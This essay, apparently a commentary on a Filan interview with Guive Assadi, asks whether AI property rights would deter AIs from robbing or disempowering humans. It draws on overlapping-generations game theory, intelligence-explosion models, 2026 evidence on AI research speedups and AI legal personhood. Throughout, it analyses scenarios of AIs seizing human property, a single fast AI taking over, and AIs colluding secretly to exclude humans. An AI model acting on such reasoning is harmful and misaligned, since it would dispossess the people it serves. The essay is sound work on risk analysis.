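AIs would have more reason to fear a robbery of humans if they expected to end up in the humans' position. Guive Assadi thinks they would expect this, because newer AIs will one day make the present ones obsolete. Once nobody will pay for an AI's work because better agents exist, an AI with savings would be a rentier like the humans.

### Three kinds of AI

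Assadi described a ranking to Filan with humans at the bottom, followed by "A", "B" and "C" AIs in order of increasing ability. The three kinds of AI divide the work and humans do none of it. Assadi thinks that if AIs robbed the humans, the A AIs would worry that they were next.

Filan's objection that AIs work and humans don't applies even to the A AIs. They produce less than the others, but they still produce something, so the B and C AIs could sensibly keep them and cut out only those who produce nothing.

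Assadi again replied that this difference may not last, and that the A AIs could be harmed by a rule they had helped to make. He compared the rule to the old saying that whoever does not work shall not eat. The B AIs have the same reason to worry about the C AIs, and the C AIs about their successors.

This is a good answer to Filan, but it assumes that AIs care what happens to them after they stop working. An AI that spends its wages on computing power as fast as it earns them has little for anyone to take. Assadi suggested that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their savings, like startup founders who work very hard for ten years and then sail around the world. Filan replied that people retire mainly because they age, and that a company building an AI to work wouldn't want it to wish to stop. Assadi agreed and said he didn't want to base any argument on the idea.

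Upgrades might also keep an AI from becoming obsolete. But if Assadi is right that AIs' values drift as people modify them, a large upgrade could change what an AI wants. The old AI might then regard the upgraded one as a successor it had to worry about.

### Whether progress would ever stop

Filan found it plausible that AIs would keep improving after they had overtaken humans. But he thought engineers might eventually make every possible improvement to what can be built from each atom of matter, and the AIs built at that point would not have to fear being overtaken by better ones.

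Assadi answered that physical inventions are only part of economic progress. The economy is more productive than it was a century ago partly because people have found better ways to manage large corporations, and such discoveries might continue after basic science is finished. Even without progress, fashions would change. When he was twelve, American children wore Silly Bandz, animal-shaped rubber bracelets. The AIs that are best at making Silly Bandz might not be the best at making whatever replaces them. He called this very speculative.

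Changes in fashion are a poor substitute for progress in this argument, because they change who earns the most money but not necessarily who would win a fight. An AI that makes last year's bracelets may be able to defend its property as well as its rivals can, and its products may come back into fashion. Humans in 2100, by contrast, would be permanently less capable than the AIs around them.

### Strikes, higher wages and copies

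Suppose some AIs can't be overtaken. In Filan's example, they make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AIs make up the other 40 percent, and humans do no work. The strongest AIs have no reason to fear for their property. But the weaker AIs might still restrain them by striking, as Assadi expects them to, or by demanding higher wages.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the weaker AIs earn $30 billion a year and save half of it. If the strongest AIs rob the humans, the weaker AIs see a 20 percent chance of losing their own savings too, so each dollar of wages is worth only 90 cents to them. They would need about 11 percent more pay to be as well off as before, which would cost the strongest AIs $3.3 billion a year. If the humans' property yields only $2 billion a year, the strongest AIs would lose money by robbing them.

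Filan objected that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. This would make conquest more tempting for AIs than for people, since Californians who seized Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves. The mere possibility of replacement also limits what the weaker AIs can demand. If copies of the strongest AIs could do the same work for $31 billion a year, the weaker AIs could raise their pay by at most $1 billion before losing their jobs, so the robbery would be profitable.

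Assadi answered that small AIs may always suit simple, repetitive jobs. If the copies would cost $60 billion a year, the threat to replace the weaker AIs is not credible. Killing them would achieve little, because the strongest AIs would then have to build more small models.

However, the strongest AIs could build the new models to own nothing and want nothing beyond their work, and such models would have no reason to strike. The strike argument therefore works only if weaker AIs are cheap to employ, expensive to replace and hard to redesign, and have some bargaining power. An AI whose savings have become less safe would like more pay, but it may accept the old wage if it has no better offer.

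### Cooperation between generations

Economists have studied a more general version of Assadi's argument, in which players grow old and leave a game while new players keep joining. Cremer showed in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) that people with finite lives can have more reason to cooperate if their organisation has no end. For example, a young lawyer may do dull work for the senior partners because she expects young lawyers to do the same for her later. Cremer found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

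In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved that such players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough. The basic reason, according to the economist David Pearce (quoted on an economics blog by yyasuda, 2005), is that a young person who cheats would lose the benefits of cooperation for the rest of their life.

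Applied to AIs, the rule could be to spare obsolete owners who spared those before them, and to rob obsolete owners who did not. An AI that follows this rule gives up some loot now for a better chance of keeping its own property later. It gains by sparing its predecessors if

p × d × V > c

where p is the chance that newer AIs will overtake it, d is the value today of a dollar it will have at that time, V is what it would lose if those AIs robbed it, and c is what it gives up by not robbing its predecessors. Suppose robbing them would increase an AI's wealth by 5 percent, so c is 0.05. If being robbed later would cost it half its present wealth, V is 0.5. With d at 0.9, the AI should spare its predecessors if p is greater than 0.05 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5), or about 11 percent.

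The result depends a lot on timing. If d is 0.9 for each year of delay and the AI expects that newer AIs might overtake it in ten years rather than one, the chance of that has to be greater than 29 percent to deter it. If it expects to be safe for 22 years or more, even the certainty of being overtaken afterward won't deter it.

The condition also assumes that an overtaken AI will keep its property if it spared humans and lose it if it didn't. If an AI thinks that sparing humans would reduce its chance of being robbed by only 20 percentage points, the left side shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the chance of being overtaken must exceed 56 percent for the condition to hold. If newer AIs won't care how it treated humans, the condition fails however likely the AI is to be overtaken.

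### Why a known ending is dangerous

Suppose everyone knows that the C AIs will be the last generation. They have no successors to fear, so they will rob the B AIs no matter how the B AIs have behaved. The B AIs can foresee this. They would gain nothing by sparing the A AIs, so they will rob them. The A AIs can foresee all of this too, so they will rob the humans immediately. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, calls this kind of unravelling the Chainstore Paradox.

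An uncertain ending need not have this effect. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the generation that overtakes it will know it is the last and will rob everyone. The rule then protects the AI in only 70 percent of cases, so the chance of being overtaken that makes sparing its predecessors the better choice rises from 11 percent to about 16 percent. An AI that expects further progress would still do better by sparing them.

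But the ending must be uncertain enough that no generation knows it is the last. If every AI knows that progress can't last beyond the tenth generation, the tenth generation will know it is the last, and the unravelling can start there. Filan's physical limit therefore matters more than it may seem, because AIs could perhaps calculate roughly when they would reach it. Assadi's changing fashions would help if they left no generation certain that it was safe from being overtaken.

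Even an endless game doesn't guarantee cooperation. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) explains the folk theorem for a general audience: patient players who expect to keep meeting can cooperate without outside enforcement if they can monitor one another. The theorem also allows a very large number of other stable outcomes, including many in which AIs spare each other and rob humans.

Binmore also describes a pattern that supports Assadi's argument. Social insiders usually punish each other mildly, because they or their friends could be punished next. His extreme example is Napoleon, whom the victorious powers only exiled to Elba, since "any ruler may be overthrown". But California could adopt very harsh sentences for a third offence, even one as minor as stealing a pizza, because middle-class voters never expect to commit one. People seem to be much more merciful to those whose place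 they might one day take.

### A pension game

Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, tested whether people cooperate in this way. They recruited 77 participants at a Dutch university and arranged players in lines. Each player after the first saw what everyone earlier had done, then chose once whether to help the player before them or be selfish. The table gives a player's earnings in guilders.

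| Player's own choice | If the next player helps | If the next player is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the previous player | 50 | 15 |
| Is selfish | 70 | 30 |

If a player expects the next one to help only those who have helped, helping earns 50 and selfishness earns 30. The line had a 10 percent chance of ending after each choice, which still allows cooperation in theory, but only 5 of 31 choices were helpful. When the researchers passed on advice to help as long as every earlier player had helped, and explained why this was in everyone's interest, 11 of 30 were.

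The participants also wrote down full strategies, which the researchers combined in a million simulated lines. With the advice, the rate of helping started at 37 percent and soon fell to 7 percent, because after one selfish player, everyone who followed the strict rule stopped helping for good. A more forgiving rule, which did not count punishing a selfish player as selfish, raised the average to 23 percent. Selfish players still earned about as much as the others, with less risk.

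Xu and Potters (2018), in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, replaced members either one at a time or both at once, and found at best weak evidence that overlapping membership encourages cooperation. AIs might understand these games better than students do, and would have much more at stake. But the experiments suggest that people can fail to adopt a rule that is in everyone's interest, even after someone explains it to them. They also suggest that Assadi should hope for a forgiving rule, because under a strict one, a single robbery by one generation of AIs could end the protection of every later generation.

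### Helping people who can never contribute

Philosophers have debated a similar problem in theories that treat justice as rules people follow because everyone gains. According to the vulnerability objection, such rules would give nothing to people who can't contribute, such as someone severely disabled from birth. Hume's weak creatures are an early example of the problem. *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf, 2011) replies that self-interested people can sustain rules that include those who can't contribute.

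Assadi's evidence is the Provider-Recipient game, which *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) explains in detail. In each round, providers produce something valuable and meet recipients. An active recipient can reject a low offer and destroy the good, but an inactive one can do nothing. The rule is to give half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. Anyone who gives an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty, and active recipients reject every offer from a guilty provider, so a provider who cheats a helpless partner loses out later. Assadi's argument requires something very similar to happen when an AI robs a human.

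Sugden's (2019) *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* uses a simpler game based on British workers who collected money for sick colleagues before there was a welfare state. In an example with invented numbers, a group has ten members, and one of them, chosen at random, falls sick each month. Each healthy member can give up 1 unit of well-being to provide the sick person with 3, except for one member who can never contribute.

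| Rule | Average monthly gain for a member who can contribute |
|---|---|
| Nobody helps | 0 |
| Everyone able to contribute helps any sick member in good standing | 1.5 |
| The same, but nobody helps the member who can never contribute | 1.6 |

Under the second rule, a worker who refuses to help the tenth member saves 1 but loses good standing. If the worker then falls sick the next month, a one in ten chance, the eight other contributors withhold 24. The expected loss is 2.4, which is more than the 1 saved, so helping is worthwhile. Vanderschraaf is right that selfish people can keep such a rule going.

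Eriksson objects that they would do even better under the third rule. If it's easy to identify the people who will never contribute, self-interested members have no reason to choose a rule that includes them. This objection is serious in the case of AIs, because they could easily identify humans. Eriksson suggests that humans may have evolved to share widely because keeping track of who was permanently unable to help took more attention than it saved. A society of AIs with good records would save very little attention by including humans.

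Sugden thinks the second rule is an example of humanity rather than justice, because the tenth member gives the others nothing. People might still adopt it, since it's a small step from "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" to "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can". Once the rule existed, self-interest would help maintain it. But people would probably adopt it largely out of sympathy, which AIs may not have.

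*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates three claims: that rules of mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, that they don't guarantee protection, and that they probably won't provide it. The Provider-Recipient game refutes only the first. Humans would want some answer to the third before relying on AIs for protection.

Assadi has one advantage over Vanderschraaf because AIs would inherit a property system that already included humans, whereas Eriksson asks what rules self-interested people would choose when starting afresh. AIs would have to abandon the second rule together to reach the third, and the first AI to try might lose good standing. This makes the inclusive rule safer than it looks in the table. But the gain from leaving out the tenth member is only 0.1 a month, whereas AIs that left out humans could take everything humans owned.

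### A rule that covers only obsolete AIs

The A AIs could protect their own retirement without protecting humans. They could support a rule that nobody may rob an obsolete AI, and still help to rob the humans. Every later generation of AIs would benefit from this rule as much as from one that included humans, and the A AIs would be richer. Expecting to become obsolete doesn't make a rule that protects only AIs any less attractive to them.

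Assadi's best reply is probably that the A AIs can't control what later AIs will learn from the robbery. The A AIs may say that they robbed humans for not being AIs, but the C AIs could conclude that the strong are allowed to rob the useless. The C AIs might even think that the A AIs have more in common with humans than with C AIs.

The A AIs would hope to move the boundary once and then keep it fixed. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, argue that if conditions stay the same, a later generation in the first generation's situation must do as well as the first one did. If the A AIs can profit by robbing their predecessors and then announcing a new rule, the B AIs should be able to do the same to them, which is a good reason to doubt that a new rule would last.

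Assadi's argument is less persuasive if AIs robbing humans is different from newer AIs robbing older ones. The difference between AIs and humans is easy to recognise, while A and B AIs might differ only in version number. B AIs that robbed the A AIs would find it harder to convince the C AIs that the new boundary was a natural place to stop. The argument therefore works best if successive kinds of AI are very different from each other, and worst if they all regard themselves as one group.

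### Why the young do not rob the old

Many retired people own a lot and no longer produce anything, which seems to support Assadi's argument. He told Filan he didn't want to rest too much on the comparison, because humans have particular norms about old people. Some of the reasons the young leave old people's property alone would apply to AIs more easily than others.

| Reason for restraint among people | Would it protect obsolete AIs? | Would it protect humans? |
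|---|---|---|
| The young expect to be old one day | Yes, if AIs expect newer ones to overtake them | Only if later AIs treat humans and obsolete AIs alike |
| The young love their parents and grandparents | Only if AIs care about older models | Only if AIs care about humans |
| Old people vote, own firms and hold office | Perhaps, if obsolete AIs keep some power | Less and less as AIs take over the work of government |
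| It's hard to organise a robbery without being caught | Yes, unless AIs become very good at secret agreements | Yes, under the same condition |

The first reason is stronger among people than it would be among AIs. Almost every young person knows that they will join today's pensioners in old age if they live long enough, but no AI will ever become a human. A closer comparison would be a law that took the savings only of retired people born abroad. A young citizen born in the country could support it and still expect to keep their own savings in retirement, unless they suspected that the government would soon extend the law to other groups.

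AIs may also have more control over their successors than people have over theirs. The economist Rangel notes that people can't make binding contracts with those who haven't been born, so parents who pay for schools can only hope that their children will support them later. AIs couldn't sign contracts with unbuilt AIs either, but they might help design them. If AIs could reliably build successors that respected their property, they would have little reason to care what lesson those successors drew from the robbery of humans. They would have much more reason to worry about setting a bad example if they found their successors as hard to control as humans may find AIs.

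## One AI or many, and how fast they arrive

The risk of setting a bad example can restrain an AI only if others are there to learn from it. Guive Assadi agrees with his critics that his argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world, because it would have no rival or trading partner whose trust it needed. He says an AI that could kill all the humans by itself and develop nanotechnology (machines that work at the scale of atoms) in three days would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything".

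This AI is dangerous because it has no equally strong rivals and needs no human help. If it still needed people to run power stations and chip factories, robbing them would mean losing their work. If it didn't need people but had equally strong rivals, it might still want them to trust it. A group of AIs could be just as dangerous if its members were united and needed nobody outside the group.

Filan asked Assadi about one AI that pulls ahead slowly, and about twenty AIs that all pull ahead fast. Assadi thought both were worse than many AIs arriving gradually, but less bad than one AI that moves very fast. He had no strong view on which of the two was worse. A single slow AI would need human workers and suppliers for years, so trade would restrain it for a while, but nobody would be left to restrain it afterward. Twenty fast AIs would have reason to fear each other, but they would have spent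 little time under the same law as humans and might write their own property rules that leave humans out.

It can also be hard to say how many AIs there are. A company might run a million copies of one model, all with the same goals. If the copies trusted each other completely, they would count as one AI for this argument, even if they had separate bank accounts.

### What Assadi's risk estimate covers

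Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps double that if they don't. This estimate leaves out smaller losses, so an owner could be robbed in a future that Assadi would count as a success. He expects many states with different mixtures of humans and AIs, and continued wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property. He doesn't rule out nationalist movements among AIs.

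He doesn't think property rights would help against a single AI or united group that suddenly outgrew everyone else. He likes law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal to make companies pay punitive damages, which are meant to deter as well as compensate, if they come close to causing an intelligence explosion. He also thinks it's possible that nothing would help.

The value of his proposal therefore depends heavily on how likely a sudden takeover is. Suppose the risk of a sudden takeover is 7.5 percent with or without property rights, and other kinds of revolt, which property rights would prevent, bring the total to 15 percent. Property rights then halve the risk. But if the chance of a sudden takeover were 40 percent, the total risk would be about 45 percent without property rights and 40 percent with them. They would still help, but people would have much more reason to concentrate on preventing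 a sudden takeover.

### How AI research could speed itself up

People who expect a sudden takeover usually expect AIs to improve AI software, which would make them better at improving it further. Assadi thinks the best model of this process comes from Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who borrowed it from growth economics. They call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which progress drives further progress without additional computing hardware.

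The result depends on a number called r, which is unrelated to the r used earlier for an AI's risk of being robbed. Here, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software becomes twice as efficient when the same chips can do twice as much with it. If S is software efficiency and R is all the research effort so far, and both start at 1, then

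S = R^r

Suppose AIs running on a fixed number of chips do all the research, so that the pace of research is proportional to S. Each doubling of R takes twice as much effort as the previous one, but the AIs are 2^r times as productive, so it takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling of research effort | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
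|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

If r is below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r stays above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and the model predicts infinite progress in a finite time. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point as researchers run out of improvements. If r is above 1 today, an explosion could start, but we couldn't tell from r's current value how far it would go.

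Nobody has measured r well. Davidson collected estimates from several fields, and Assadi trusts the one for computer chess most because Epoch AI, a research group, had a continuous record of accepted changes to the chess program Stockfish. That estimate, about 0.8, is also the lowest. Other estimates use much cruder measures of research effort, such as how many computer science degrees Britain awarded. Outside AI, researchers usually find values below 1 where the data are good, as with soybean yields, but estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1. In 2025, Davidson used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

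Assadi thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that r has been above 1 for AI in recent years, but only a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion. He gives the explosion lower odds because past research had more and more chips and data to work with, while an explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips. The AIs would also have to produce their own data, which could teach them new facts about chess but not about geography. Today's models learn from text that internet users wrote and from training material that specialist companies sell.

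These are good reasons to expect r to be lower during an explosion than in the past. But Assadi's numbers imply an 80 to 90 percent chance that shortages of chips and data would prevent an explosion even if past r was above 1, which is a lot of confidence to place in an argument nobody had been able to test.

### The evidence from 2026

The best new evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

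Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the findings made him much more confident that AIs will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. Research sped up because AIs were doing more of the work, even though the chip supply was growing no faster than before. This counts against the strongest version of Assadi's objection, that extra research labour achieves little without extra chips.

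But the supply of chips was still growing, so the experience at Anthropic doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Davidson thinks a shortage could still appear later, and that some new methods may work only in larger training runs. A single doubling in speed is also possible when r is below 1. He concludes that whether progress will keep accelerating "could go either way". Assadi's estimate predates this evidence and now looks too low, though the evidence doesn't show by how much.

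Even without an intelligence explosion, progress could be too fast for Assadi's plan. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if it didn't keep accelerating. Changes that would otherwise have taken thirty years might take ten to fifteen. In Filan's picture of 2100, AIs become part of the human property system over a few decades, but legislatures might not have that long.

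The length of task that AIs can complete is another measure of speed. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported in March 2026, about a month after Filan's interview with Assadi, that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. So it had probably passed the ten-hour mark that Assadi asked Filan about. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If it kept doubling at that pace from November's 27 hours, it would reach about 270 hours in a year and pass 1,000 hours in the middle of 2028. That is about six months of full-time work, the length at which Filan guessed AIs might become hard to align.

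AI companies' records of their own work show much shorter tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

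Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such records should replace forecasts based on METR's tests. He compares estimates of how long a task, measured in human working time, AIs can complete 80 percent of the time. One extrapolation from METR's results put this at 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes for its agents.

Naam is right that success on tidy tests exaggerates how much real work an AI can do alone. But an agent that fails half the time can still greatly speed up research if its failures are easy to spot and retrying takes little time or money. The proportion of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed also doubled in seven months. The records are better evidence against a takeover this year than against rapid progress over the next few years.

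### Whether uneven skills buy time

Assadi's other reason to expect a gradual arrival is that AIs' abilities don't correlate in the same way as people's. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Someone who can rotate shapes in their head, for example, probably also has a large vocabulary. AIs that are good at mathematics also tend to do well on history questions, but their overall pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from people's. Assadi concludes that AIs won't suddenly go from being too primitive to take part in the economy to being too advanced to need humans, but will work alongside people for a while and become used to human property law.

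Several of his examples are already out of date. He wrote that AIs could solve mathematics olympiad problems but struggled to shop online, book a flight or beat Pokémon. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, with help from software that extracted information from the game. OpenAI now sells personal agents called Dots that can make purchases through accounts their users connect, as Fortune reported in December 2026. He also thought AIs weren't ready to replace junior programmers, but they can now often complete programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. His example of changing a light bulb is less dated, because the task requires a robot with good hands.

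AIs' skills are still uneven in other ways. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and may not extend to work that is harder to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

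Assadi therefore seems right that AIs will not overtake humans at everything at once. But the overlap could still be short. The weaknesses he listed at the end of 2025 were mostly gone a year later, and AIs are improving quickly at programming, which could help them overcome the rest. Robots and factories take longer to build than software, so the need for manual labour may protect people for longer than the need for human judgement.

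Even a long overlap might not be enough, because AIs can work with people for decades without owning anything. They would then depend on human workers and customers but have no savings to lose if property law collapsed.

### How close the leading developers are

No single developer is clearly ahead of the rest. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. This makes it more likely that the world will have several kinds of powerful AI, as Assadi hopes. But rankings of public models leave out the stronger ones that companies keep for their own use. One reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose records he used.

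A small lead could also become decisive if progress accelerated. Suppose one company is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If software efficiency doubles once a year, the leader's software is only about 19 percent more efficient than the rival's. If progress speeds up until efficiency doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader's software more than 8,000 times as efficient. The rival might catch up by copying or stealing the leader's methods, but it would have very little time to do so. A close race therefore makes one dominant AI unlikely if progress is gradual, but is much less reassuring if progress is fast.

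### What AIs can own today

AI agents already spend a lot of money, but none of it is legally theirs. If a Dot orders a pair of shoes, the user pays for them and owns them. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that American laws such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognise deals made by software without treating the software as a person. The law treats the software as an extension of its user, so its mistakes are treated as the user's own, like a slip of the pen.

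To own property, an AI would need legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Governments can give this to almost anything. Corporations have it, and so do temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could extend it to AIs, but that none has to and none should for now. He worries that companies would use AIs to avoid responsibility. For example, if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing.

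This is a serious objection to giving AIs duties without assets. It is weaker against Assadi's proposal, since an AI with savings could pay damages. But a company could still leave a risky AI with far too little money to pay for the harm it might cause, so the law would need to require insurance or a minimum level of assets.

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction from Assadi. In 2022 Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AIs, animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a law forbidding government bodies to grant or recognise such personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further. It proposed to declare that AIs are not sentient and to bar them from serving as company directors or owning land, financial accounts or intellectual property. Anything they produced would have belonged to the people or organisations responsible for them.

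An AI could be allowed to manage property without owning it. Chesterman notes that some scholars compare AIs to Roman slaves who managed a fund called a *peculium*. The slave could trade with the money, but it legally belonged to the master, who could take it back. A company could let an AI manage and reinvest part of what the AI earned, even where the law denied AIs personhood. The AI would then have something to lose in a revolution. But it would hold the fund only with its owner's permission, and might learn that those with more power can take property from those with less.

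Assadi thinks AIs are most likely to rob humans if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. Laws like Utah's could help create that separation by keeping every AI outside the property system, however useful it became. Legislatures could repeal these laws, but that might take years of argument, and AIs may become powerful first.

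## How humans could lose their property lawfully

Even if legislatures let AIs own property and every AI obeys the law, humans could end up with very little, because people can lose property lawfully through poor investments, bad sales and taxes.

### Income without work

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that fortunes tend to grow without limit because rich people save more than poor people and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers' wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would end this effect. Owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries, and would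 then receive nearly all of it.

This would be very bad for many humans whatever AIs did. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022. Secure property rights do little for someone with no property and no wage. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to be almost useless for production in an automated economy.

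The essay's prediction that some families could end up owning galaxies assumes that the owners are human. The essay aims only to explore what follows from Piketty's model, which is a reasonable way to study inequality among humans, but it doesn't explain why humans would still own the capital.

Mowshowitz objects that they discuss charitable trusts, but not AIs, as future owners of capital. If AIs are allowed to own capital, he expects them to earn the best returns and end up with all of it, even if everyone respects human property. He adds that if humans weren't losing their wealth fast enough, AIs might agree among themselves to take the rest while still respecting each other's property. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also finds it odd that such capable AIs would stay under human control and the property laws of 2025. Like Yudkowsky in his remark about the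 crayon card, Thompson doubts that AIs would obey the law. Mowshowitz's point about returns is harder to answer, because it applies even if they do.

### Growing more slowly than AIs

Trammell and Patel's argument about rich and poor humans could apply even better to AIs and humans. An AI that wants to grow richer can reinvest nearly everything it earns, while people have to spend some of their income on food. A person who overspends also couldn't recover by getting a job. Suppose a family has $1 million that earns 5 percent a year, and it spends $60,000 a year. It spends only $10,000 more than it earns in the first year, but the money will run out in about 37 years, and the children will have no wages to rebuild their savings. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

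In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares future humans to Europe's landowning aristocrats. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and went to people who understood those businesses better. The landowners could have kept up by buying a small share of every new company, but this is hard even now, since no fund holds every start-up.

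Millidge thinks even small losses would add up. If old owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they keep about 37 percent of their original share after 100 rounds. If they lose half each round, they keep about 3 percent after five. He believes the historical loss per round was probably more than half.

One reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another replied that this average leaves out the families that lost everything to revolution or land reform. A third argued that if AIs were completely loyal to their owners, humans would have managers and workers as good as anyone's and could keep most of the capital. This seems the best objection, but that outcome would be less likely under Assadi's proposal, because AIs would own themselves and may keep their wages.

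### What a shrinking share would cost

Becoming a smaller part of the economy is different from becoming poor. Suppose humans and AIs each own half of everything. Human wealth grows at 3 percent a year and AI wealth at 5 percent, both compounding continuously. After t years, the human share is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.02 × t))

| Years | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth, compared with the start | Land that humans could buy, if its price rises as fast as total wealth |
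|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 time | 100% |
| 50 | 27% | 4.5 times | 54% |
| 100 | 12% | 20 times | 24% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 403 times | 3.6% |

After a century, humans own only about 12 percent of everything but are 20 times richer than at the start. They are far better off if they spend the money on medicine or clothes, which machines can make more of. Their share matters for goods like land, which nobody can make much more of, as the last column shows. If AIs bid up the price of land, people who are 20 times richer can afford only a quarter as much of it as before. The same could happen to energy.

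Trammell and Patel give some reason to think this problem is distant. Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But they expect that share of income to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually but doesn't consider this a catastrophe. He told Filan that humans in such a world would have no reason to fight a war with AIs. Mowshowitz wouldn't mind owning a small share either if the political system were stable. In that case, he writes, he would gladly be a thousand times richer and never age while other people owned galaxies.

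A small share could be enough to live on, but it gives its owner little power. Someone who owns 1 percent of a company can receive large dividends and still be unable to stop the other shareholders from changing the rules. But AIs would also gain less by stealing a small share than a large one.

### Bargains between unequal minds

Humans could also sell what they own for too little. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that people sometimes accept deals that are bad for them, so an AI that is good at dealing with people could get more from them than we would expect from today's economy. Some of these deals would be fraudulent, and a court could cancel them if anyone noticed the fraud.

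A buyer who knows more than the seller can often profit without committing fraud. In 1815 a merchant in New Orleans learned that the war between the United States and Britain had ended, and bought tobacco before the news became public. The price soon rose by 30 to 50 percent. The Supreme Court held in 1817 that a buyer in this position had no duty to tell the seller. AIs might have this kind of advantage in almost every deal with a human. The history of American Indian land sales also shows that a sale can look voluntary on paper even when the seller was under great pressure.

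An owner who never sells anything can also lose wealth. Millidge notes that shareholders have little control over managers, who know far more about the business. If an AI manager paid other AIs too much for supplies, human shareholders might be unable to tell.

People could protect themselves by hiring their own AI advisers. Trammell and Patel expect that investors with the same budget will eventually get equally good advice. This would help a lot if the advisers were loyal, although richer investors could pay for better ones. Suppose bad bargains still cost humans 1 percent of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows by 2 percent a year instead of 3. After a century they would be about 7 times as rich instead of 20, and their share of total wealth would be below 5 percent instead of 12.

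### Taxes that idle owners cannot pay

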